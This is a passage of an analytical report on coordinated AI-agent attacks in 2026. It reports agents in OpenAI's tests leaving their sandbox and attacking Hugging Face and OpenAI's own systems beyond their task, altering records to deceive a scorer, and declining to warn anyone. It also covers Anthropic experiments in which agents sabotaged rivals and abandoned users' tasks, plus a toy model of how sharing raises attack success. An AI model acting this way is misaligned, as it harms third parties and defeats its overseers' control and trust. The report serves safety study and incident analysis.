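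The evidence is much weaker for the tools. Working together helped agents build modified targets and ways to falsify records faster, but one agent with enough time might have managed both. Some agents falsified a command's output before the best-known technique appeared, which suggests that at least the first step did not need the group. METR says it can't judge how difficult these achievements were without further experiments. It also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

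By 13 July, the group had not achieved its main aim of finding a general way around the scorer. Within four hours it had found a method that would have passed, and it then spent days on a problem OpenAI had never set. METR did not closely examine the agents' final submissions, so it is unclear whether the board raised their scores. A fair test would be to rerun the same tasks with the same budgets but no board. METR could not do that because OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model and said even its own researchers could no longer use it.

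## 10 to 20 July 2026: The attack on Hugging Face and why it happened

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' attempts to fool a scorer that OpenAI wasn't running. Hugging Face hosts some datasets that record AI agents taking security tests. At about 08:00 UTC on 9 July, PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the message board, noticed one from CyberGym, a test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The dataset's owner had to approve each reader, so the agent asked on the board whether anyone had a login for Hugging Face. METR believes this request started the search that led to the attack.

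The agents were also gaining a base outside OpenAI. Early that morning, according to OpenAI, one of them had posted a key and instructions for breaking into a CyberGym program run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing provider. Five hours later, agents were running their own commands there. This gave them freer use of the internet, and they later worked on attacking Hugging Face from this base.

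### From exposed passwords to a first leak

At about 09:40 on 10 July, agent 38148c took up the request, probably because another agent, MARB051, had assigned it. It quickly found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left in a public dataset, and posted them on the board. METR mentions two credentials, while OpenAI mentions 14. Agents spent the rest of the day trying to open accounts and asking for access to private datasets. The owners of a few datasets approved their requests, but others didn't reply, and Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots.

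Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose internal files when it processed an uploaded dataset. At 04:38, the server returned its configuration, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service. The credentials were on the board less than half an hour later.

An agent called CURRENT then reproduced the leak and posted its version, so other agents had a confirmed method to copy. MARB051 read about the leak and reasoned that it was more important than its own project, an attempt to tamper with the scorer. It switched to Hugging Face, alerted the others and created a place on the board to organise the work. Agents in other test runs repeated the leak and downloaded private datasets. One of them used a production credential from the board to obtain keys to Hugging Face's cloud storage, then reported on the board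 that the keys worked.

### From one server to connected systems

Until that afternoon, the agents could read files on Hugging Face's servers but could not run programs there. Then an agent confirmed, without running a command, that a specially prepared dataset could make a server run one. Soon afterwards, at 16:07, an agent that METR identifies as JAN183411 used the same method to run the first command. These were apparently two agents, but OpenAI doesn't say so outright or explain how the method would have passed from one to the other. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol later repeated the attack on a different server.

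That evening, an agent set up a way to control the compromised servers through a public dataset on Hugging Face. The dataset held both the instructions and the results, and became a second shared store. An agent in a separate test run read four of the result files, which described Hugging Face's servers, cloud accounts and databases. It could then use this information without accessing the servers itself.

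JAN183411 and another agent, LILY, began to coordinate the attack and assign other agents to "lanes", or areas of work. Shortly before midnight, an agent found a key to the system that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, groups of machines that run as one. It used the key to list about 54 clusters. OpenAI describes the resulting access to one cluster as equivalent to an administrator's but read-only. Early on 12 July, agents started their own programs in two other clusters, so they could change Hugging Face's systems as well as inspect them. In under 13 hours, the agents had gone from running code on one server to having administrative access across several clusters.

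Some agents copied passwords and keys from Hugging Face's systems, in encrypted form, to places anyone could reach. Agents in other runs later downloaded and decrypted them. The means of decrypting them must also have passed between the agents, but OpenAI doesn't say how.

The attack continued after its eleven main coordinators stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, because the remaining agents still had working credentials. Agents had extracted a key to Hugging Face's private network the previous evening. Agents used it almost 27 hours later, nearly a day after the coordinators stopped, to connect their base on Modal to the network. Two hours after that, they were downloading Hugging Face's source code. OpenAI does not say whether the agent that used the key was the one that found it.

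### What Hugging Face lost and what it could see

By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the servers that process datasets. They gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging platform. The private data they took included two CyberGym files, of 16 and 731 megabytes. On 13 July, agents modified a private code repository and proposed the change as a draft, but the change never became part of Hugging Face's software.

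Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the damage more narrowly as access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. It does not mention the code repositories, but the company had not yet finished its assessment. Hugging Face found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean.

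To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. OpenAI had switched off comparable safeguards for the agents that carried out the attack.

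Hugging Face concluded from its logs that an "autonomous agent framework", probably built on a tool for security research, had run the campaign from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. It did not know which model was behind the attack. The guess about the tool was a good one, since the agents were taking a security test, but the description suggests a single system built to attack. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published eleven days later, still refers to "the agent" in the singular.

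Hugging Face could tell that the attack was automated, but its logs did not contain the agents' messages, so it could not determine whether a person had directed the agents or they had begun cooperating by themselves. Its analysts also tried to separate real damage from "decoy activity", but METR describes no deliberate decoys, and some of this activity may just have been hundreds of agents trying the same things. Victims of other attacks could make similar mistakes, so their reports are weak evidence of how the attacking agents were organised.

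### How many agents took part

Before the first leak, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. METR counts an agent as taking part if it was clearly helping, for example by searching for exposed Hugging Face credentials, so agents could be counted before anyone had broken in. Within hours of the leak, the share rose above 90%. The credentials that 38148c found had already been on the board for 19 hours without most agents joining. They apparently joined because they now had a method that had worked and that they could copy.

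METR gives three figures for the number of agents, and they count different things:

- About 1,200 agents used the message board at some point between 8 and 13 July.
- About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to a search of all the transcripts by an AI classifier.
- There were 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of these joined it.

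Ninety percent of 533 is about 480, so roughly 200 of the 700 participants must have come from outside this group. They presumably reached the board shortly before the attack or during it. Many of the 500 board users who never took part had probably stopped running before 11 July or arrived after the attack had died down. The figure of over 90% therefore applies to agents already on the board when the attack started. About 58% of all board users took part, and at most a few percent of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched.

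The records show that hundreds of agents joined the attack, but some may have done so only briefly. On the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of messages and files on the board concerned the attack, as did about 90% of the messages METR's classifier rated most important. Yet 38148c had found both the credentials and the first leak, and the records don't show that the attack needed hundreds of agents.

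### What the agents wanted

OpenAI and METR emphasise different motives. OpenAI writes that the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks, and gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example of trying to steal answers. METR thinks the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. It had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, around 08:00 to 09:00 on 11 July, and label every reason they gave:

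| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI agents labeled each attacker with one main motive for joining. For about 60%, it was to understand the scorer, and for about 30%, it was to find solutions or records of other attempts. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. The two categories also overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution, show how the scorer had judged that attempt, or both.

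METR's explanation still fits better with what the agents already had. They could already compute their flags, so a stolen one would have been worth little, but they had no way to satisfy the scorer they imagined. OpenAI's explanation may fit the beginning of the search better, because on 8 July agents were asking on the board for public material about the tests on Hugging Face. The difference matters for prevention, because if a developer only locked away its answers, agents would still have a reason to attack anything that might contain information about the scoring.

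OpenAI's instructions had encouraged the agents' mistake. OpenAI told each agent to use only the specified flaw and said it would fail if it used another approach. An agent whose flaw could not produce the flag therefore had no permitted way to pass. It also had good reason to expect a check on its approach, although no such check existed.

Many agents had only a vague idea of how Hugging Face could help. JAN183411 reasoned that old logs might contain new ideas even if every attempt in them had failed. It also reasoned that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem". The newcomer that had inherited PHASEONE10841's notes hoped that Hugging Face's network was somehow connected to the practice targets, in which case the agents could replace the targets with easier ones. It told other agents to look for a connection. They found none, and the newcomer seems to have lost interest.

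METR found that the attack produced nothing useful for tricking the scorer, and suggests that this contributed to the drop in activity on 12 July. OpenAI writes that the group "successfully completed its objectives", but that is true only of the break-in.

### Whether the agents knew they were doing wrong

At first, it seemed the agents might not have understood that they were hacking. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the models "may not have even considered the work 'cheating'". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent was mapping out what it could do, somewhat cautiously, and had not been trying to break things.

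METR later examined the agents' written reasoning in a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that what they or others were doing went beyond the task. One noted that the user had authorised only the practice server and not Hugging Face's systems. Another recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the test.

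Carreira may still have been right about the caution. One agent chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another decided that the activity was malicious and took no part. But such doubts rarely changed what agents did. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that thought of warning a person, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. Some agents also altered parts of their own records, apparently to deceive the scorer they imagined.

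The attackers cited other agents' participation as a justification, but only 25 of the 100 joiners appeared to be responding to an assignment or a division of labour. Most seem to have decided to join after seeing what the others were doing. The board therefore spread the attack partly by showing agents that it was under way, and partly by giving them the means to take part.

### The conditions that made it possible

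OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, a model that kept working on them for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its goal. Disabled safeguards and a server that all the agents could write to also contributed.

The evidence is strongest for the impossible tasks. The 198 tasks that no model had solved were only 22% of ExploitGym's 898, but 93% of those discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved:

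(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A task that nobody has solved isn't necessarily impossible, and the number of impossible tasks is uncertain. ExploitGym estimates that the specified flaw is not enough to solve about 30 to 40% of tasks. That is more than the 22% without a correct answer, perhaps because models obtained some flags in unintended ways. If OpenAI spread its agents evenly over the tasks, either figure would mean that thousands of agents had no legitimate way to succeed.

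Agents with higher budget limits joined the board more often, probably because they had more time to look around when they got stuck. OpenAI set the limits, some far above those of its public products, so a difference between the agents is a less likely explanation.

The internal research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to improve its persistence and collaboration, among other abilities. It drove the main chain of the attack. Most of the actions OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6 Sol reused something already available. For example, one GPT-5.6 agent took a credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. A less persistent model may join an attack that it would not start, but only about 5% of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so they would probably have made none of the few breakthroughs even if each was as likely to make one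 as an agent running on the other model.

OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests about hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at their best. METR did not test whether the classifiers would have prevented the attack, but thinks they would probably have stopped many of its steps.

These conditions led to a joint attack because the agents could post their findings on a shared server. A persistent agent with an impossible task might have escaped its sandbox without the server, but it would have had to carry out the rest of the attack alone. Through the server's message board, one agent's success changed the plans of hundreds of agents within hours.

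These conditions were less rare than OpenAI suggests, since most of them were already present in late June. Agents taking the same test then used a message board and broke into the package cache, though they did not attack an outside company. OpenAI later restarted the test with the impossible tasks still in it.

### The test with production settings

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model taking ExploitGym tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the model with the instructions and surrounding software of a public product. The research tests had used shorter, more general instructions. This suggests that much of the behaviour depended on how OpenAI ran its models, and that fairly simple measures might greatly reduce it.

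But OpenAI gives few details. It attributes the result to the ChatGPT software in one place and to Codex, its programming tool, in another. It doesn't name the model it tested or give the rates, only saying that the rate "can" fall this much. It also doesn't say whether the agents had a message board to join. Without one, the experiment would measure how often an agent starts trouble, but not how often it joins trouble that others have started, as most of the attackers did in July.

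A hundredfold drop in the rate for each agent might therefore mean a larger or smaller drop in the risk of a joint attack. If the drop applied directly to the number of attackers, 700 would become seven. Those seven might never find each other, and the attack could fail completely. But if one of them were as capable as 38148c, which made the first two breakthroughs, a serious attack could still follow.

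OpenAI also replayed some of the July runs through a second safeguard, in which another model reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. This safeguard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made both checks after it knew what had happened, and it reports no false alarm rate. Alerts also help only if somebody acts on them, and in June staff let the test continue after an alert.

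### Who noticed first

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. On Thursday 16 July, the company wrote only that it had detected the attack "earlier this week". METR found that Hugging Face shut the agents out on Monday 13 July, about two days after the first leak. The agents had done much of the damage over the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that serious alerts had not always reached staff that quickly.

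OpenAI read Hugging Face's disclosure and contacted the company on 17 July to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. It did not yet suspect its agents, which were still running and had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. Early on 13 July, agents had prepared another attack on the package cache but held it back while they waited for a signal from other agents. They launched it more than five hours later, stole the key that the cache used to authenticate administrators, and left copies of stolen material and code in parts of the cache that other agents could read. Six days later, on 19 July, agents in a separate test run, running a different internal model, found this material and used it to regain administrator access.

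An alert about agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems started the investigation at 12:03 on 19 July. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the attack only when Hugging Face traced it to OpenAI. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert.

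The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in another organisation's account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. The exchange came nine days after the first leak and a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

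Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 parts of the package cache that agents used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

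## August 2026: What cooperation adds to what agents can do

METR believes the July group reached milestones that its agents could not have reached alone, but it could not rerun the tests without the message board. In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments that come closer to a controlled comparison, and other researchers have compared teams with single agents on practice attacks and difficult questions. These comparisons all have to separate the effect of sharing from the effect of extra effort. A simple calculation shows when sharing should help beyond the extra effort.

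### A toy model

The toy model below uses invented numbers and leaves out nearly everything about a real intrusion except that later steps depend on earlier ones.

Suppose an attack needs k discoveries in a fixed order. Each of N agents gets one attempt at each discovery, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. An agent can't attempt a discovery until it has all the earlier ones.

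If the agents are isolated, one of them has to make every discovery by itself. Each agent manages this with probability pᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

P(isolated) = 1 − (1 − pᵏ)ᴺ

If the agents share every discovery, the whole group can move on as soon as one agent has made it. The group gets stuck at a step only if all N agents fail there, so

P(shared) = [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]ᵏ

Suppose an attack requires four independent discoveries (k = 4), an agent has a 5% chance of making each one (p = 0.05), and there are 100 agents (N = 100). An agent working alone then has a one in 160,000 chance of making all four, and the chance that at least one of 100 isolated agents does so is about 0.06%. If the agents share what they find, the group has a 99.4% chance of making each discovery and about a 98% chance of making all four.

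Copies of one model probably fail in similar ways, though, so a hundred of them are worth fewer than a hundred independent agents. If they think so alike that they count as ten, N falls to 10 in both formulas:

| Group | Isolated | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 independent agents | 0.06% | 98% |
| 100 agents that count as 10 | 0.006% | 2.6% |

Sharing still multiplies the chance of success about 400 times in the second row, but the attack now usually fails.

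The gain also depends heavily on the other numbers. If the attack needs only one discovery, the two formulas give the same result, because the agents have nothing to pass on. If each agent has a 50% chance of making each discovery, a hundred isolated agents already succeed 99.8% of the time.

The model also assumes that every agent learns of each discovery immediately, believes it and can use it. If each of the three handovers between steps instead worked only 80% of the time, and a failed handover ended the attack, the 98% would fall to about 50%.

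Finally, the isolated agents in the model get only one attempt at each step. A single agent allowed up to 100 fresh attempts at each step would also succeed 98% of the time. It would need about 80 attempts on average, compared with about 400 for the group, but the group would finish in four rounds. In this model, sharing makes up for the agents' short runs, and the group's only advantage over that single agent is that it finishes sooner.

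### Forty-five agents looking for vulnerabilities

Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents and told each one where in the code to look, which is its usual method.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Part of that difference is simply effort, so cost per finding is a better measure:

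| Search | Vulnerabilities | Tokens per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 21 | about 310,000 |
| Coordinating agents, all code | 266 | about 102,000 |
| Coordinating agents, core code only | about 133 | about 203,000 |

Across all the code, the coordinating agents were about three times as efficient as the independent agents. But roughly half of the coordinating agents' findings were outside the core directories, and Anthropic had confined the independent agents to those directories. The coordinating agents could search wherever they expected easy finds, and a lone agent with the same freedom might have searched the same places. Much of the apparent gain from cooperation may therefore have come from being able to choose where to search.

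When Anthropic counted only the core code, it judged the two methods comparable in tokens per finding. The table still shows an advantage of about one and a half times for the coordinating agents, even though it includes tokens they spent outside the core code. They found vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so at 6.5 million tokens they would have found about 32 in the core code, compared with 21 for the other method. This is weak evidence because there was only one run of each kind.

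The unequal budgets could also hide a benefit of cooperation. Searches usually slow down after finding the easy cases, but the coordinating agents kept up their rate of finding flaws for four times as many tokens. Independent agents might not have managed that, because they can't tell which flaws others have already reported. Anthropic could test this by giving 45 agents the same freedom and the same 27 million tokens without a forum, but it reports no such run.

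Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, and Anthropic concludes that the methods are largely complementary. But the coordinating agents missed only nine of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found, and they found 254 that the independent agents missed. The nine do show that a large group with a forum can miss things that an agent finds when it is told to look in a particular place. The small overlap is weak evidence about the effect of cooperation, since two independent searches with different instructions might also have had few findings in common.

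The coordinating agents built tools for themselves and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that coordination will eventually outperform uncoordinated search. For now, the choice of model may matter more than coordination, since a coordinating group running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities.

### Building something together

Agents looking for flaws don't need each other's results, so if one misses a flaw, the others can carry on. To see what happens when agents do depend on each other, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents shared a forum and a code repository, and they proposed changes that the group could merge into the main version.

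All the games were bad. They didn't run at a speed people could play, and their interfaces were hard to understand. Anthropic tried telling the agents which kinds of team to form and putting one agent in charge as chief executive, but neither made much difference.

The models differed in how they worked together. In groups of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. This problem got worse as the groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files.

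Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. If an agent wrote a share o of a file, the others wrote 1 − o. The agent's score is the average of 1 − o over its files, weighted by o:

S = Σ o(1 − o) / Σ o

An agent that wrote all of one file and a tenth of another scores only 0.08, so a few small edits to other agents' work don't make it look cooperative. An agent that wrote half of every file it touched scores 0.5. Only Claude Sonnet 5 had both a fairly high score and a high rate of merged changes.

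Sonnet 5 was the newest model in the test, and it worked on shared files more successfully than Mythos Preview, which belongs to a more capable class of Claude models. The ability to work together apparently depends on more than general ability. No single agent built the same game for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether any group was worth its cost. For an attacker, keeping agents to separate files would often be good enough, because they can search separate machines without editing the same thing. That approach would be less useful for a complicated program that several agents have to write together.

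Agents with incompatible instructions did worse still at first. In the experiment where three agents each tried to translate the same program into a different programming language, all the models soon assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging them. Some disguised harmful code as another agent's work. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours, but dozens with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 never did.

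More capable models weren't consistently more peaceful. Mythos agents often locked the others out before negotiating. In several episodes, agents running Mythos 5 agreed to hold a contest between the three versions of the program. The agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and when it won, the others abandoned their users' tasks. An agreement between agents can therefore override their users' instructions, even when the agents start out as rivals.

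### When agents make the same choice

The toy model's estimate fell from 98% to 2.6% because its agents thought alike. Anthropic found many signs that actual agents do too. When it asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects had similar failures, although they could have warned each other. In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs gave their first story the same title.

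Agents that all make the same choice can also use up a shared resource. In one experiment, agents with no way to coordinate had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They flooded it with requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. A forum where agents agree on rules might prevent this, but Anthropic says that depends on the agents' instructions and the model's willingness to cooperate.

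Agents can coordinate even without messaging each other. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list, so an observer looking only for messages would have missed the coordination.

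Anthropic expects agents to be less uniform outside the laboratory, where they will have different histories and often run on different models. It says agents differ only in their context, the surrounding software and the model. If every agent reads the same notes, they lose one of the few reasons they had to try different approaches. In the toy model's terms, sharing lets more agents use a discovery but may reduce the number of independent attempts at the next one. Nobody has measured the size of that reduction in an attack. A group could limit it by dividing up the work, as some of the July agents tried to do.

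### Evidence that no agent has in full

Sharing should be most useful when each agent knows something the others don't. Anthropic tested this by giving groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The information known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while the facts that identified the right one were split between them. To choose correctly, the agents had to mention what only they knew and take each other's information seriously.

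Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models chose correctly 17 to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, because the agents tended to base their choice on what they all already knew. A single agent that had all the facts got nearly every case right.

Although the agents in this test had a working channel and a common goal, most groups would have done better to put every fact into one agent's context and let it decide. An attacking team could do the same if the facts fit in one context window.

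A second experiment tested whether agents can tell when a source is unreliable. An agent made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but it could discover the lying by comparing reports that overlapped. At higher lying rates, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

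Anthropic notes that fixing one of these weaknesses tends to worsen the other. An agent that trusts others more will listen to the one agent with decisive evidence, but it will also believe the liar. People use reputation and other institutions to decide whom to trust, but agents mostly lack these. The July agents' signatures were a small step towards such an institution. Trust matters less when agents can test what they are told, for example by trying a password.

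### What one agent can do alone

The value of cooperation also depends on how much a single agent can achieve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 on tests in simulated company networks, which each model had to work through alone. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a network called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

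AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on these networks and expected them to get further with more. A larger token budget therefore helps a single agent a good deal.

These results were out of date by December. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no route the designers had deliberately left open. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that a solution took GPT-6.2 Astra a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

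Sharing context can't improve much on 12 successes in 12 runs. It could still save time, but so could running isolated copies. Someone who started 12 separate runs and stopped the rest when the first finished might expect a result in roughly five hours for perhaps $600 to $700 in total, which is about three times as fast as the median run and about four times the cost.

A real company would be harder to attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was watching the network and responding, and that it had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. But AISI regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

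Models still fail many tasks in other tests. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's average success rate on complete attack scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate tests on real software and hardware, it solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the top category. In *CyberPersistBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five somewhat older models on keeping access to a system after an initial break-in. Given three attempts per task, the models completed about 28 to 45% of tasks, but only 5.5 to 13.3% when the system had defences switched on.

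Those last figures are close to the 5% in the toy model, but putting them straight into the formula would be wrong, because a model that succeeds on 5% of tasks may solve the same few tasks every time and have no chance at the rest. In that case, a hundred copies would do no better than one. Sharing helps with steps that an agent sometimes gets right, but it can't supply an ability that every agent in the group lacks.

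Cooperation can, however, let a weaker agent benefit from a stronger one, as when agents running GPT-5.6 Sol used credentials that others had posted in July. At each step, a group of weaker and stronger agents may be able to get as far as the member best at that step, if the other agents can use the result.

The time horizons of single agents have also grown faster than the March 2026 forecast of autonomous campaigns assumed. The forecast used a doubling time of eight months, but AISI had already revised its own estimate to 4.7 months in February, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, the 7.2 doublings that the forecast required would take under three years instead of nearly five, even if agents shared no context.

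### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

Qi and colleagues published the most direct comparison on security tasks in May 2026. They gave 25 capture-the-flag exercises to a team of agents and to a single agent, using four models from 2025. With GPT-5, the team's success rate was 28 to 40 percentage points higher than the single agent's in each of five categories. Averaged over all the tasks, the team succeeded about 45% of the time and the single agent about 10%. Qi and colleagues conclude that coordination explains how effective the attacks were more than the model's ability does.

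The comparison between the team and the single agent wasn't fully equal. The team's software ran its commands automatically, but a person had to type in the single agent's commands and copy back the results. Both had a time limit of one hour. With GPT-5, the single agent took between about 45 and 65 minutes on average, depending on the task, while the team usually took under 30. Some of the single agent's failures may have happened only because the person couldn't type fast enough. Qi and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, but the limit they specify for both sides is a time limit, and they don't report how many tokens each side used.

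The team also kept notes on what it had learned from one run to the next, which the single agent apparently did not. On exercises that involve working out how a program functions, the team solved almost nothing in its first run, just like the single agent, but about 80% by its fifth. On web exercises, it rose from about 40% to 80% by its second run. Each category had only five exercises, so a single exercise accounts for 20 percentage points. Even so, most of the team's advantage seems to have come after it had notes from earlier runs. This is decent evidence that passing context from earlier agents to later ones helps, but much weaker evidence that dividing work among agents does. A single agent with the same notes might have closed much of the gap.

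Qi and colleagues also had a team and a single agent try to talk a simulated executive into giving up secrets. Over ten rounds, the team obtained 14 secrets and the single agent seven, but the executive detected the team in six rounds and the single agent in two. These results don't support the paper's claim that the team was at lower risk of detection. The team may have been easier to notice because more agents were asking questions.

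*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (April 2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that require combining several facts, giving both the same limit on reasoning tokens. Across three model families and five ways of organising a team, the single agent did as well as the team or better. The paper concludes that extra computing and the way systems handle context explain many of the gains reported for teams.

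The equal-cost result comes from tests on questions, not attacks. It also has an important exception, which is that teams could do better once a single agent's ability to use its context had deteriorated far enough. Short questions rarely cause that, but an intrusion lasting several days might. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt claims about teams on short exercises, but a weaker reason to doubt claims about long attacks.

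### Which kinds of work gain from sharing

Research on ordinary teams seems at first to contradict the toy model, in which sharing helps most when the attack is a long chain of dependent steps. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that teams tend to gain on tasks that divide into parallel parts, but can do worse than a single agent when the steps depend closely on one another, because communication takes effort and causes errors.

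The difference lies in what agents have to hand over. In the toy model, a step is hard to complete but its result is easy to pass on. A working password may take hours to find, but it fits in one line and the next agent can test it immediately. In a large software project, each step may be fairly easy, but an agent needs to understand a lot of other agents' work to do it properly. Anthropic observes that for agents, passing on context takes about as much effort as acting on it. If so, an agent often gains little from a long account of work it could do itself, but a great deal from a short result it would probably never have found.

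Agents should therefore gain most from sharing working credentials, tested methods and tools, and information that some of them can't obtain themselves. They gain less when they search separate places for separate flaws, because most of the benefit then comes from extra effort and better choices of where to look. When evidence is split among them, discussing it can lead to a worse decision than one agent would make with all the facts. Writing a complicated program together remains difficult for all but the newest models. On a task that one agent already completes every time, a group can save time but can't raise the success rate.

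An intrusion includes all these kinds of work, but it depends so heavily on credentials and access that attackers probably gain more from sharing than most users of agent teams do. The size of that gain is still unknown. AISI's Zero Energy network would be a good place to measure it, using GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved the network alone. If a group of Sol agents with a shared store succeeded where the same number of isolated agents with the same number of tokens failed, the difference would be due to sharing.

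## July to December 2026: Attackers use teams of agents

Attackers were running teams of agents against governments and companies while researchers were still testing what sharing context adds. The best-documented case lasted from 1 to 4 July 2026 and ended four days before OpenAI's agents opened the message board they used against Hugging Face. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity company, learned of the campaign from an online archive of the attackers' files.

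### Four days in Taiwan

The attackers built their system from Hermes and OpenClaw, two free programs for running agents. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes up to eight subagents working at once, each with its own target or technique. Over 12 waves, they mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts, and took internal database passwords and more than 2,500 personnel records. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the attack started from a single government portal.

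The agents then turned to government suppliers, a government email system, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Reports differ on how far they got. SecurityBrief Asia writes that the operation "moved into" the nuclear agency and the energy companies, but Dream itself, quoted by CyberScoop, said the attackers were "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses. Scanning doesn't show that the attackers got in, so most of the confirmed damage was probably in the government systems.

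The weaknesses were ordinary, such as predictable passwords and test features that developers had left in live software. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told TechRadar that the agents "invented nothing new".

### How one wave informed the next

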